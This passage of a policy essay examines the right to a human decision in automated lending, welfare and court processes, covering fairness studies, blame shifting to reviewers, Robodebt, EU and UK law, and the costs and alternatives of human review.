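| Applicants who would repay | 84 | 72 |
| Refused although they would repay | 12 | 36 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 14% | 50% |

A good borrower in District B is three and a half times as likely to be refused. Huq notes that studies of bail algorithms have shown that no program can equalise all the common measures of error between such groups. Huq regards this as an equality problem that human decision-makers share.

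The proposal is weakest when a good program makes a mistake about someone. In Taylor's case, Huq thinks the important question is whether the system was flawed, not whether it made an error about her. If the background check was generally sound, she would have had no claim. A right to contest would at least let her correct the record, and a legal system could recognise both rights.

Cary Coglianese suggests in The Regulatory Review that people may eventually stop calling for human decisions and call for a right to better ones made by machines. One example is eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. But frequent traders probably have more disputes and would return anyway, so the tool may not be the cause. Coglianese's point about delay is stronger, because some people wait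 years for an official to rule on their claim, and many of them might prefer a quick automated answer.

### What people find fair

Two experiments in Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, supported the common objection that people find robot judges less fair than human ones. But in some circumstances, participants thought a hearing before a machine was no less fair than one before a human.

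People's opinion of a decision also depends on the result they get. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment on redistributing money, over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker. But they rated human decisions more favourably, and their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and their ideas of a fair division. There is less evidence on how the stakes affect people's opinions. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reviews research suggesting that people may tolerate fewer errors and expect more human oversight when a decision could do serious harm.

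Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants to evaluate decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The gap in perceived fairness disappeared when a human had the final say over an algorithm's recommendation, even if that human barely examined it. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among some others. This is a problem for the argument that people should have the right because human decisions feel fairer, since rubber-stamped decisions apparently feel fair too.

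Wang and colleagues tested whether applicants want human involvement and appeals only because these correct errors. They had 1,919 American job seekers each make eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, what recourse applicants had, and whether 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified people were wrongly rejected. Giving a human the decision made job seekers about 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system, nearly the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. A human re-review after rejection added 16 points, the option of a human from the start added 13, and an independent bias audit added 7.

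If job seekers wanted the re-review mainly to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more mistakes. The value they placed on it hardly changed, and the researchers could rule out a shift of more than three points. This suggests that people value an appeal partly for its own sake. But the descriptions did not say how well the re-review worked, and job seekers who doubted it would catch errors might have answered the same way. The job seekers were also comparing descriptions, so their answers may not predict how they would feel after a real rejection.

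### A new human right

The law professor Yuval Shany argued in December 2023 that the right to a human decision was "well on its way" to recognition as a universal human right. *From digital rights to international human rights* compares its progress with that of earlier human rights, whose supporters made moral claims, analysed the problem and its harms, and showed broad political support. Lawmakers have defended the right by citing dignity, discrimination, arbitrary power and the rapid spread of AI. They have seldom argued that it has support across many nations, though Shany expected that to change.

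An African Union treaty containing a right to a human decision came into force in June 2023, and China's 2021 data protection law lets people reject certain fully automated decisions. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Uruguay among the other governments that have endorsed the right. Many such endorsements are in non-binding ethics guidelines.

Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, calls these criteria mostly descriptive. They show how new human rights have gained recognition, but not whether this one should. Shany could therefore be right about where the law is heading even if Huq is right that the usual justifications are weak.

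Recognizing a human decision as a human right would change the argument, because human rights belong to everyone and governments cannot revoke them in exchange for better average results. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) similarly argues, about automated legal decisions, that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if some calculation predicts they would be better off. Article 22 of the GDPR is less strict, since it lets people explicitly consent to automated decisions.

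### Deciding and answering

Wanting someone to answer for a decision is different from wanting a person to make it. A railway company answers for a faulty signal even though no employee chose the wrong colour. Similarly, a bank can answer for its program if an employee can explain a refusal, correct it and arrange compensation. A recruiter who approves rejections after three seconds each has formally made the decisions but cannot answer for them.

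An ordinary loan refusal seldom involves mercy or a dispute about the aims of lending, so the applicant mostly needs a person who can answer for it. A prison sentence involves both mercy and disputes about the aims of punishment, so a human should decide it.

| Reason | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Dignity | A choice between a person and a program; a good machine satisfies many people |
| Being heard, to correct a mistake | A good machine, if it can accept new evidence and change the result; otherwise a human who answers |
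| Being heard, as a sign of respect | For many people, a human who answers |
| Receiving reasons | A good machine can give them; a human must answer for whether they are fair |
| Evidence before blame | Evidence about the individual, and a human who listens to the explanation |
| Mercy, or a choice between competing aims | A human who decides |
| Someone responsible | A human who answers, with the power to put things right |

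## Who is held responsible when a human signs off

A bank can answer for its program only if someone there has the power to correct mistakes. A rule that a human must sign every decision identifies a person, but that person does not always have this power. Courts and regulators may also make one party pay for a wrong decision while managers or newspapers blame another.

### One wrong refusal

In the earlier example, a bank refused a woman a loan over a debt she had paid off years ago. Suppose a software company sold the bank a program that treats a debt as unpaid unless the record contains a particular closing code, and some lenders use a different code. The bank requires a loan officer to sign every refusal and expects 160 files in an eight-hour day, which leaves three minutes for each. The officer sees "unpaid debt" on the screen and signs. The woman borrows elsewhere at a higher rate,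 which costs her an extra €1,500.

In the EU she would claim against the bank. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, an organisation that breaks the rules must compensate the people it harms unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. The officer's signature makes part of her claim harder. If three minutes with the file count as real involvement, the refusal falls outside Article 22, and she loses both its ban on solely automated decisions and its right to human intervention. She can still argue that the bank used inaccurate data.

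The bank may try to recover the money from the software company, but its contract will probably limit what it gets. According to *Humans Outside the Loop*, such limits distance the makers of AI products from the harm the products do. Suppose the closing-code fault cost 2,000 applicants €1,500 each and all of them claimed. The bank would owe €3 million. If the contract caps the software company's liability at one year's licence fee of €200,000, the bank bears the other €2.8 million. The contract may also require bank staff to check every result, which lets the software company argue that the bank's own check failed.

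Suing the developer would not help the applicants much. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, not a more expensive loan. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* explains that in the United States, a skilled professional who stands between a manufacturer and the person harmed can prevent the manufacturer from being held liable.

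The loan officer will probably pay nothing, because employers normally bear the cost of mistakes their staff make at work. The practical risk is that a manager who wants to know what went wrong will find the officer's name beside the refusal and nothing about a closing code. Yet the developer could have prevented all 2,000 errors by changing one rule, while the officer would have had to ask each applicant for proof of payment, in three minutes.

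### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct reading of the reactor's water level, so the operators relied on the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. But managers had known for weeks before the accident that a pipe kept clogging, and had chosen not to shut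 the reactor down.

Thirty years later, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic. The autopilot handed control to the pilots, who raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

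The developer of a lending program has much the same protection if the contract says that staff must check every result. If a result is wrong, the developer can say that the program worked as described and that the staff's check failed.

Elish argues that the blame stopped with the operators and pilots, though she does not deny that they made mistakes. Her evidence is a small number of accidents and their press coverage, mostly American, and she says she is writing about perceived blame, not legal liability. In her counterexample, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press and the lawsuits blamed the computer and its manufacturer. The machine had shown its operators nothing that would have let them notice the overdoses, and the story broke nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault.

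A wrongly refused loan rarely makes the news, so loan officers are rarely blamed in public. The risk is much greater for a prison official who approves leave for someone who then commits a murder. Reporters can find out who signed within a day, while it may take a year to learn how often the risk score misses dangerous people. This helps explain why, as Martínez Cristóbal argues, officials in Catalonia might prefer to follow the score. An official who follows it can blame the program for a bad decision, though the agency can still blame the official.

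### Nine reasons to have a human

Lawmakers who require a human decision-maker rarely say what purpose that person should serve. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine possible purposes, which the table applies to the loan officer.

| Role | What the loan officer would be there to do |
|---|---|
| Correction | Catch results that are wrong, biased or unsuitable for this applicant |
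| Resilience | Take over, or stop the lending, when the program breaks down |
| Justification | Give the applicant reasons |
| Dignity | Show the applicant respect by considering the case |
| Accountability | Bear the responsibility |
| Stand-in | Show that the bank has done something about the risk |
| Friction | Slow the decisions down |
| Warm body | Keep a job |
| Interface | Enter the details and pass on the result |

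An officer who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is there to explain refusals must understand how the program works, but doesn't need the power to overrule it. One who is there to take the blame only has to be present. A bank can easily defend having an officer on the grounds that they correct errors, while giving them no power to change the result. This is close to Green's complaint that oversight legitimises faulty tools.

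Crootof and colleagues also show that if the law blames the person on the spot, a designer has reason to put a person there, even one who cannot affect the outcome. A doctor who follows a wrong AI diagnosis is more likely to be liable than the developer, though the law is unsettled. By contrast, IDx-DR diagnoses eye disease without a doctor's involvement, so the company behind it had to plan for liability itself and carries its own malpractice insurance.

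Having a human sign off can also protect a decision from legal challenge. Most successful American lawsuits against government algorithms have attacked the procedure. Teachers in Houston, for example, won a ruling in 2017 because they could not examine the secret formula behind their performance scores. An agency that adds an official to the process can say that the official, rather than the formula, made the decision.

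Liability can also discourage people from overruling an AI system. Some scholars expect that once a system becomes the accepted standard of care, a doctor who departs from its advice and turns out to be wrong will be liable. American doctors who prescribe opioids already face a similar pressure. Many states make them consult an algorithm that scores the patient's risk of misuse. Its maker insists that the score does not replace the doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing.

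### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had almost no human reviewers to blame. From 2015 the government compared the income benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with the yearly income on their tax records. Staff had previously investigated mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Under the scheme, a computer sent the recipient a letter, and the recipient had to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips from years before. If the recipient did not reply or could not find the payslips, the program spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

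This simple calculation was wrong for anyone whose income varied. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income while she claimed benefits in the second half. The program would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so as having hidden A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits.

The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. By law the government had to establish that a person owed a debt, but in practice the scheme made people prove that they didn't. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. By then it had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It refunded what it had collected, cancelled the rest and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another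 A$475 million in compensation.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, condemned the scheme in July 2023 as "crude and cruel". The following year the public service regulator found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken its code of conduct. Because no junior official had signed off each debt, it may have been easier to see that the people who had designed and defended the scheme were at fault. But that took years, and in the meantime recipients could not argue their case to an official who had their file.

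Robodebt is strong evidence against removing human checks, but it doesn't show that a signature would have been enough. An official who approved 500 debts a day, each calculated from averaged income, would have seen only the same averages. The old process protected people because staff looked for the missing evidence before claiming the money.

An American case gives some idea of how much human reviewers help. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment claims. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often no longer checked. If they didn't reply, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a human was involved. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a 44% error rate is still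 far too high. After a class action, the state promised to involve a human in every finding of fraud.

### What the EU's AI Act requires, and from whom

The EU's *AI Act* (2024) divides the duty of human oversight for high-risk systems between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Article 14 covers the system's design, and Article 26 covers its use. High-risk systems include most programs that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants.

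| Duty | Who must carry it out |
|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | Provider, Article 14 |
| Enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias | Provider, Article 14 |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployer, Article 26 |
| Follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and report serious incidents | Deployer, Article 26 |
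| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | Deployer, Article 26 |
| Tell people that the system makes or helps to make decisions about them | Deployer, Article 26 |

None of these duties falls on the reviewer personally. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a separate Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them, the National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, Article 26 will not protect a loan officer who has three minutes per file.

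Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the Act because it required users of these systems only to follow the provider's instructions. Users had no duty to train the overseer or give that person any authority, so "nobody is really responsible for the human-machine system as a whole". The final Article 26 fixes part of this problem but still sets no limit on workload. A regulator could reasonably say, however, that an officer without enough time lacks the "support" it requires. The provider does not have to find out how many files its customers give each officer.

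Their other worry also applies to the final text. Article 14 describes an overseer who understands the system, resists automation bias and knows when to disregard the output. After an accident, a company could blame its employee for not meeting that description.

### Developers and deployers in Britain

British law has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Deployers often have less power and money, and are not in the best position to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants an AI Bill and a new regulator, and thinks responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Its recommendations include due diligence duties for both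 developers and deployers, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026).

The committee's view of how companies shift liability rests on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings, not on a count of contracts. Its principle also wouldn't always make the developer liable. In the loan example, the developer was best able to correct the closing code, but only the bank could give its officer more than three minutes. A law that made only developers liable would leave banks with little reason to care about their reviewers.

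The government had two months to reply. The deadline has passed without any commitments, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, a page by Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence.

British public bodies must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before making a decision, a duty much older than AI. In 1976 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this test when it ruled against an education secretary who had tried to overturn a decision by Tameside council about its schools. Samiul Huq (not the Huq who wrote *A Right to a Human Decision*) argues that the duty applies when AI advises and a person decides. The law firm Browne Jacobson gives councils similar advice in *AI in local decision making*. A council that cannot explain where an important input came from, or how good it is, may struggle to defend its decision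 in court.

Suppose a housing officer rejects an applicant because a program rates her need as low. Britain's Article 22A does not help her if the officer was meaningfully involved. She can still argue, under the duty of inquiry, that the officer relied on the rating without taking reasonable steps to find out what it was based on. She brings that claim against the council, not the officer.

The duty does not bind banks or private employers. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* treats it as part of the law on rationality, which leaves officials considerable freedom to decide how much inquiry is enough. A successful applicant usually gets a new decision but no money.

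### When it is fair to name a person

The best argument for keeping a named human in the process is that someone who wants a decision put right needs a person to deal with. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way. Removing the loan officer would not make the developer any easier to reach. The Robodebt letters went out without an official's judgement, and recipients had to dispute them through a website.

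The person held responsible need not be the person who signed off. Crootof and colleagues mention a Connecticut law about companies that enforce their rights electronically, for example by remotely disabling a customer's device. These companies must publish the name and number of a human who can deal with complaints. California's SB 947 similarly makes employers name a contact, though it gives workers no right to sue. British banks must go further and make named senior managers responsible for each main part of the business. The regulator can fine a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. In the loan example, the responsible manager would be the head of lending, who chose the program and set the target of 160 files.

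Sometimes it is fair to blame the reviewer too. Crootof and colleagues say that a human might legitimately bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Power, information and judgement are close to the authority, data and competence that EU regulators already look for. Time depends on the daily target, which the officer does not set. An officer who had all four and signed without looking deserves the blame, unlike one who had only the screen and three minutes.

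American railway regulation shows how an employer could document these conditions. The rules for automatic train control require designers to keep the operator engaged, give timely warnings and explain the system's actions. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so they can check them later. A bank could record its assumption that officers catch 40% of the program's errors, then test it with planted files. If the officers catch 5% and the bank changes nothing, the record shows that management knew the check did not work. Crootof and colleagues admit that such heavy regulation may be too costly where mistakes do not kill people, but recording the assumption and testing it monthly would cost a bank very little.

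The officer also needs protection from one-sided scrutiny. If an officer overrides a refusal and the loan defaults, the bank has a loss to investigate and knows who approved it, but a wrongly confirmed refusal goes unnoticed. Unless the bank examines a sample of confirmed refusals as closely as it examines bad loans, its officers will learn that confirming a refusal is the safest choice for them.

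## How the right affects the adoption of AI, and what could replace it

A bank that must offer refused applicants a human reviewer may drop its AI lending program, launch it later, pay someone to approve refusals without examining them, or use the reviewers' findings to improve the program. Opponents of the right expect it to prevent or delay adoption, while supporters hope the reviews will improve the programs. The evidence comes from official estimates, surveys and individual cases. None of it compares similar organisations with and without the right, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

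### Programs that organisations leave unused

The British police provide the clearest example of the right stopping a program. Before February 2026, a force that used automation alone to make a harmful decision about someone had to tell that person as soon as reasonably practicable, so that they could ask for a human to reconsider it. Police sometimes chose not to use such systems because of this duty, according to the government's impact assessment, *Data (Use and Access) Act* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024). For example, telling a traveller that a system had matched them to a watchlist would warn a suspect. The duty did not apply if an officer checked the match first, but by then it could be too late to act.

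The Home Office estimated that the reviews themselves would cost about £4,200 a year in staff time, and at most £20,700. It expected about 810 cases a year nationwide and allowed up to a minute for comparing two records and 15 to 30 minutes for a complicated case. The duty to notify people was the obstacle, and the 2025 Act now lets police replace it with a human review that nobody has to request. The Home Office's assessment does not count the systems that police left unused, some of which may have been bad.

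Surveys of businesses offer similar but much less specific evidence. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of its new guidance, cites one survey in which 34% of larger British firms named regulatory compliance among the main barriers to adoption. In another, 37% of business leaders had no plans to use AI, largely because they found the rules unclear. Both surveys concern AI in general, so their results may include worries unrelated to human review, such as copyright in marketing text. About half of the organisations already making automated decisions told the ICO that unclear rules were a challenge, but they had gone ahead anyway.

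Public bodies may find the duty to explain harder than the duty to review. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written with the law firm Shoosmiths, warns that having to clearly explain the logic and consequences of a decision may limit their use of Britain's new freedom to automate. A council can hire a reviewer, but it may be unable to explain a program that it bought and does not understand.

### What the rules cost businesses

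The British government estimated that its AI and data reforms would save businesses about £7 million a year, within a range of £0.7 million to £19.4 million. Almost all of the saving is in lawyers' fees. The government started with about 835,000 businesses that use AI with personal data, and assumed that the 13% that find the ICO's guidance unclear each spend £1,278 a year on legal advice, or £139 million in total. It then assumed that the reforms would affect a fifth of that advice and make it a quarter cheaper, which would save each of these businesses about £64 a year.

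The ICO quotes a lower saving of £4.7 million a year, from the assessment made before the bill became law. It also expects each organisation to spend £111 reading the new guidance. If all 44,000 businesses that it thinks use automated decisions do so, they will spend £4.9 million in total, roughly a year's savings.

These figures leave out the most important costs and benefits: the wages of reviewers, the value of programs that businesses might now build, and the losses of people whom those programs wrongly refuse. The model also assumes that every business already obeys the law, but a company that ignored the old ban gains little when the government lifts it. According to the same assessment, Article 22 is "rarely applied or considered in the way it was intended".

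California's estimates are larger but no more informative about human review. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) put the direct cost of its draft regulations at about $3.5 billion in the first year. That figure includes cybersecurity audits and risk assessments as well as automated decisions, and the agency narrowed the rules before adopting them. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* also estimates a saving of about $1.5 billion from less cybercrime, which is unrelated to whether a refused applicant can reach a person.

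Lobbyists on both sides objected to the result. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, predicted "significant harm" to the economy, while the campaign group Consumer Watchdog complained that the agency had cut protections under pressure from industry. The duties on automated decisions begin in January 2027, so their effects can't be tested yet.

### Humans added for appearance

In 2024, 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making. The share was 10% among large firms. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" instead, because the legal category covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In finance, 55% of AI applications involve some automated decisions, but only 2% of those are fully autonomous.

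Either most firms keep people properly involved, or many involve them just enough to avoid the legal category. Other survey results don't settle which is true. Of the organisations that use AI, 84% say they check its output and 67% say they check it significantly, but an employee who only glances at a list of names might call that checking. Regulators would learn more by asking how long each check takes and how many planted errors the staff catch.

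The SCHUFA judgment gave lenders a similar incentive. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers consider the score important but not usually decisive on its own. Lenders that use the score this way may fall outside the ruling. So may a lender that only has an employee write a sentence of reasons under each low score, unless someone checks what the employee did.

### Human control that makes a program better or more popular

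In 2025 SCHUFA also announced a new score based on 12 published criteria, which consumers can check for themselves. The judgment was probably one reason, but SCHUFA had also faced years of public criticism and a second European ruling, on explanations, in February 2025.

Some control over a program can make people more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to forecast students' test results, and paid them more for accurate forecasts. Participants could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. In a second experiment, nearly as many chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts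 by only two points. People with this limited control also made better forecasts, because more of them used the model.

Letting sceptical loan officers move a score by a few points might win them over with little loss of accuracy, but it does not give applicants the protection that the law requires. An officer who can move a score of 43 only to 45, when the cut-off is 60, has no authority to change the result, so the refusal would still be solely automated under the EU regulators' guidelines. The experiment also tested the people who use a program, so it does not show whether applicants would accept one more readily.

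### One million decisions a month

How much the right discourages adoption depends heavily on its form. Suppose a large lender makes one million automated decisions a month, a proper review takes ten minutes, and a full-time reviewer works 160 hours a month. The lender needs about 1,040 reviewers to review every decision, but only 21 if it reviews decisions on request and people request a review of 2% of them.

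The table uses the hourly staff cost from the British police estimate, £20.66.

| Arrangement | Reviews a month | Full-time reviewers | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory sign-off, ten minutes each | 1,000,000 | 1,040 | £41.3 million |
| Mandatory sign-off, one minute each | 1,000,000 | 104 | £4.1 million |
| Review on request, ten minutes each | 20,000 | 21 | £0.8 million |
| Review on request, thirty minutes each | 20,000 | 63 | £2.5 million |

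A lender that must have a person sign off every decision is under great pressure to hire 104 reviewers instead of 1,040, and at one minute per file most of them will rubber-stamp the decisions. Review on request costs less, even if reviewers spend half an hour on each case and phone the applicant. A request rate of 2% is a reasonable guess, given that Medicare Advantage patients and their doctors appealed about 0.9% of insurers' decisions on treatment requests in 2024.

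A small team can fall behind when many requests arrive at once. If the program starts misreading payslips and 50,000 people complain in one month, 21 reviewers will need about two and a half months to answer them, which is too long for an applicant whose rent is due on Friday. The lender could treat a sudden rise in requests as a sign of a fault and stop the program from refusing anyone until the lender finds the fault.

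### Nevada's unemployment appeals

In Nevada, someone who loses a claim for unemployment benefit can appeal to a referee, a state official who holds a hearing and writes a ruling. The state began working with Google on an AI tool for these appeals in September 2023, when it had a large backlog and too few referees, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The tool reads the hearing transcript and the documents, compares them with the law and drafts a ruling. Nevada uses mandatory sign-off, meaning the referee must approve the draft before it takes effect.

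Nevada officials advertised that an AI tool would produce rulings on unemployment appeals in five minutes instead of up to several hours. They told The Nevada Independent (*Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*) that human review would add 10 to 30 minutes, and that a ruling without the tool takes 10 minutes to several hours. A three-hour case would then take 15 to 35 minutes, saving more than two hours even with a careful review, but a ten-minute case would take longer than before. If managers expect every ruling in five minutes, the review is the only part that referees can cut. Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quotes the objection that the promised savings depend on a "very cursory" review.

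The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's figures do not show how referees use the tool. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the department's entry for an award, reported that decision times had fallen by up to 75%. But the department was still preparing to launch the tool in March 2026, after testing it on old appeals. By then, the backlog that had justified the project had also subsided.

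Nevada's referees have an advantage over the doctors who signed Cigna's denials, because they have heard the claimant and the employer in person. A referee may remember that the employer's witness contradicted himself, even if the draft ruling treats him as reliable. But referees also have reasons to agree with the draft, since signing it spares them extra work and an investigation. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, quotes a description of the procedure, in which a referee who disagrees must revise the ruling and the agency then investigates the discrepancy.

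If a referee signs a decision carelessly, the harm can also last, because a Nevada court may not replace the referee's judgement with its own. Pasquale contrasts this with an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, where the judges held that a minister who had to "consider" people's objections could not rely on a summary of them. A referee who remembered the hearing would probably meet that standard, but one who handled 30 cases a week and read only the AI's account might not.

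Under the contract with Google, at least 90% of the tool's rulings must be correct in the judgment of state workers, though officials want a somewhat higher rate. At exactly 90%, referees would receive 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals. If they corrected 40% of those, 60 appeals would still be decided wrongly, plus any in which a referee changed a correct draft to a wrong one. Whether that is better or worse than the old system depends on how often referees made mistakes on their own, which the contract's test does not measure.

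The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article, complains that claimants cannot opt out and may not know the tool is involved. An opt-out would let claimants have their rulings written without the tool. It would also let the state compare the two groups' results on further appeal, which would give some evidence of how well the tool works, although the people who opted out might have unusual cases.

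### When the program is better than its reviewer

Human review costs more per corrected error as programs improve. Suppose each review takes ten minutes at £20.66 an hour and the reviewer corrects 40% of the errors in the files they see. The last row uses the earlier example in which people with good cases ask for a review much more often than others.

| Program's error rate | Files reviewed | Errors corrected per 1,000 reviews | Cost per corrected error |
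|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | All | 60 | £57 |
| 5% | All | 20 | £172 |
| 1% | All | 4 | £861 |
| 5% | Only those that people ask about | 138 | £25 |

Paying £861 to prevent a wrongful refusal of unemployment benefit might still be worthwhile. But the table leaves out the correct results that reviewers change to wrong ones, so the bank would do more good by spending the money on improving the program or reviewing disputed cases.

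The reviewer's value then comes mostly from information that the program lacks, such as proof that the applicant has repaid a debt. The reviewer can also find out why the record was wrong. In the earlier example, an officer who noticed the missing closing code in one file would correct one refusal, but reporting the cause would let the bank correct the other 1,999. The table's cost per error does not include this benefit, and a manager who counts only files closed per hour will miss it too.

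Once a program is clearly better than its reviewers at predicting whether applicants will repay, the bank should ask the reviewers to check only whether the record is right, whether the applicant has supplied something new, and whether the case is of a kind the bank never tested the program on. Reviewers who override the program only for one of these reasons will reverse few correct decisions.

### What else could catch the errors

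Several other protections could do part of the reviewer's work.

| Protection | Errors it catches well | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Common faults | Rare cases, and faults that appear later |
| Random audits with planted errors | Errors that nobody complains about, and careless reviewers | Rare errors, and most individual victims |
| A right to an explanation | Wrong facts that the person can recognise | Unfair patterns across many people |
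| A second AI as reviewer | Misread documents and inconsistent results | Mistakes that both systems make |
| Collective complaints | Patterns that one person cannot prove | Isolated errors, and anything urgent |

Nevada tested the tool before using it and found that it sometimes cited the wrong state law and failed to gather information from all the documents. Poor accuracy delayed the launch, which the agency had planned since the summer of 2024, and officials say they have fixed both faults. The delay protected claimants from errors that referees might have approved.

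Tests are less likely to find rare faults. If a fault affects one applicant in 1,000, a bank that tests 500 files has about a 61% chance of seeing no example of it. If the bank then makes a million decisions a month, the fault will harm about 1,000 people every month. When a bank tests a program on old cases, it also usually treats the old decisions as correct, so a program that copies loan officers' past mistakes will score well.

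Review on request can supply better tests of the program. Each decision that a reviewer overturns on good evidence is a case with a known right answer that the program got wrong. Before the supplier updates the program, the bank can run the new version on the past year's overturned decisions to see whether it makes the same mistakes.

**Random audits with planted errors.** A random audit samples from all decisions, not just the ones people complain about. Checking 400 decisions a month, at half an hour each, takes experienced staff 200 hours. If they find 20 errors, the true error rate is probably between about 3% and 7%. The audit directly helps only those 20 people out of perhaps 50,000, so it can't replace a right to review.

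Audits and review requests work well together. Suppose a lender estimates from an audit that it makes 50,000 wrong decisions a month, and reviewers correct 5,000 of them after requests. The lender then knows that about nine out of ten wrong decisions go uncorrected, and it can look for what the people affected have in common. If most have irregular earnings, it can write to that group and offer a review.

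A bank can test its reviewers by planting errors in the cases they check and counting how many they catch. Pasquale discusses the legal scholar Adam Samaha's doubts about "thoughtfulness audits", which would check whether officials really think before they sign. Samaha finds rubber-stamping hard to define and harder to prove, and adds that the people able to order such audits are often not the ones calling for more effort. Planted errors avoid the problem of proof but not the problem of motive, because a bank that saves money on quick signatures has little incentive to expose them. A regulator could require the test and see the results.

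A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each file handles 960 a month, so 20 planted files add only three hours and twenty minutes of work. The bank has to make the errors realistic and varied, and make sure that no refusal letter goes out on a planted file.

The CJEU strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested her credit was good.

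The Court held that the company had to explain to her, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. SCHUFA had refused to tell OQ its factors and weights, and it could no longer end such a dispute simply by calling them secret.

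Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation, which applies even where a human made the final decision. Someone seriously harmed by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the decision's main elements and what part a high-risk AI system played in it. An employer therefore can't avoid this duty by having a recruiter approve 1,800 rejections in 90 minutes.

The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The Act originally set it at 2 August 2026. The amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties. An applicant could therefore argue that it already applies, while a bank could answer that lawmakers also postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so Article 86 does not yet cover any systems. Until a court decides, applicants in the EU have a stronger case under the GDPR, although its right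 to an explanation mainly concerns solely automated decisions.

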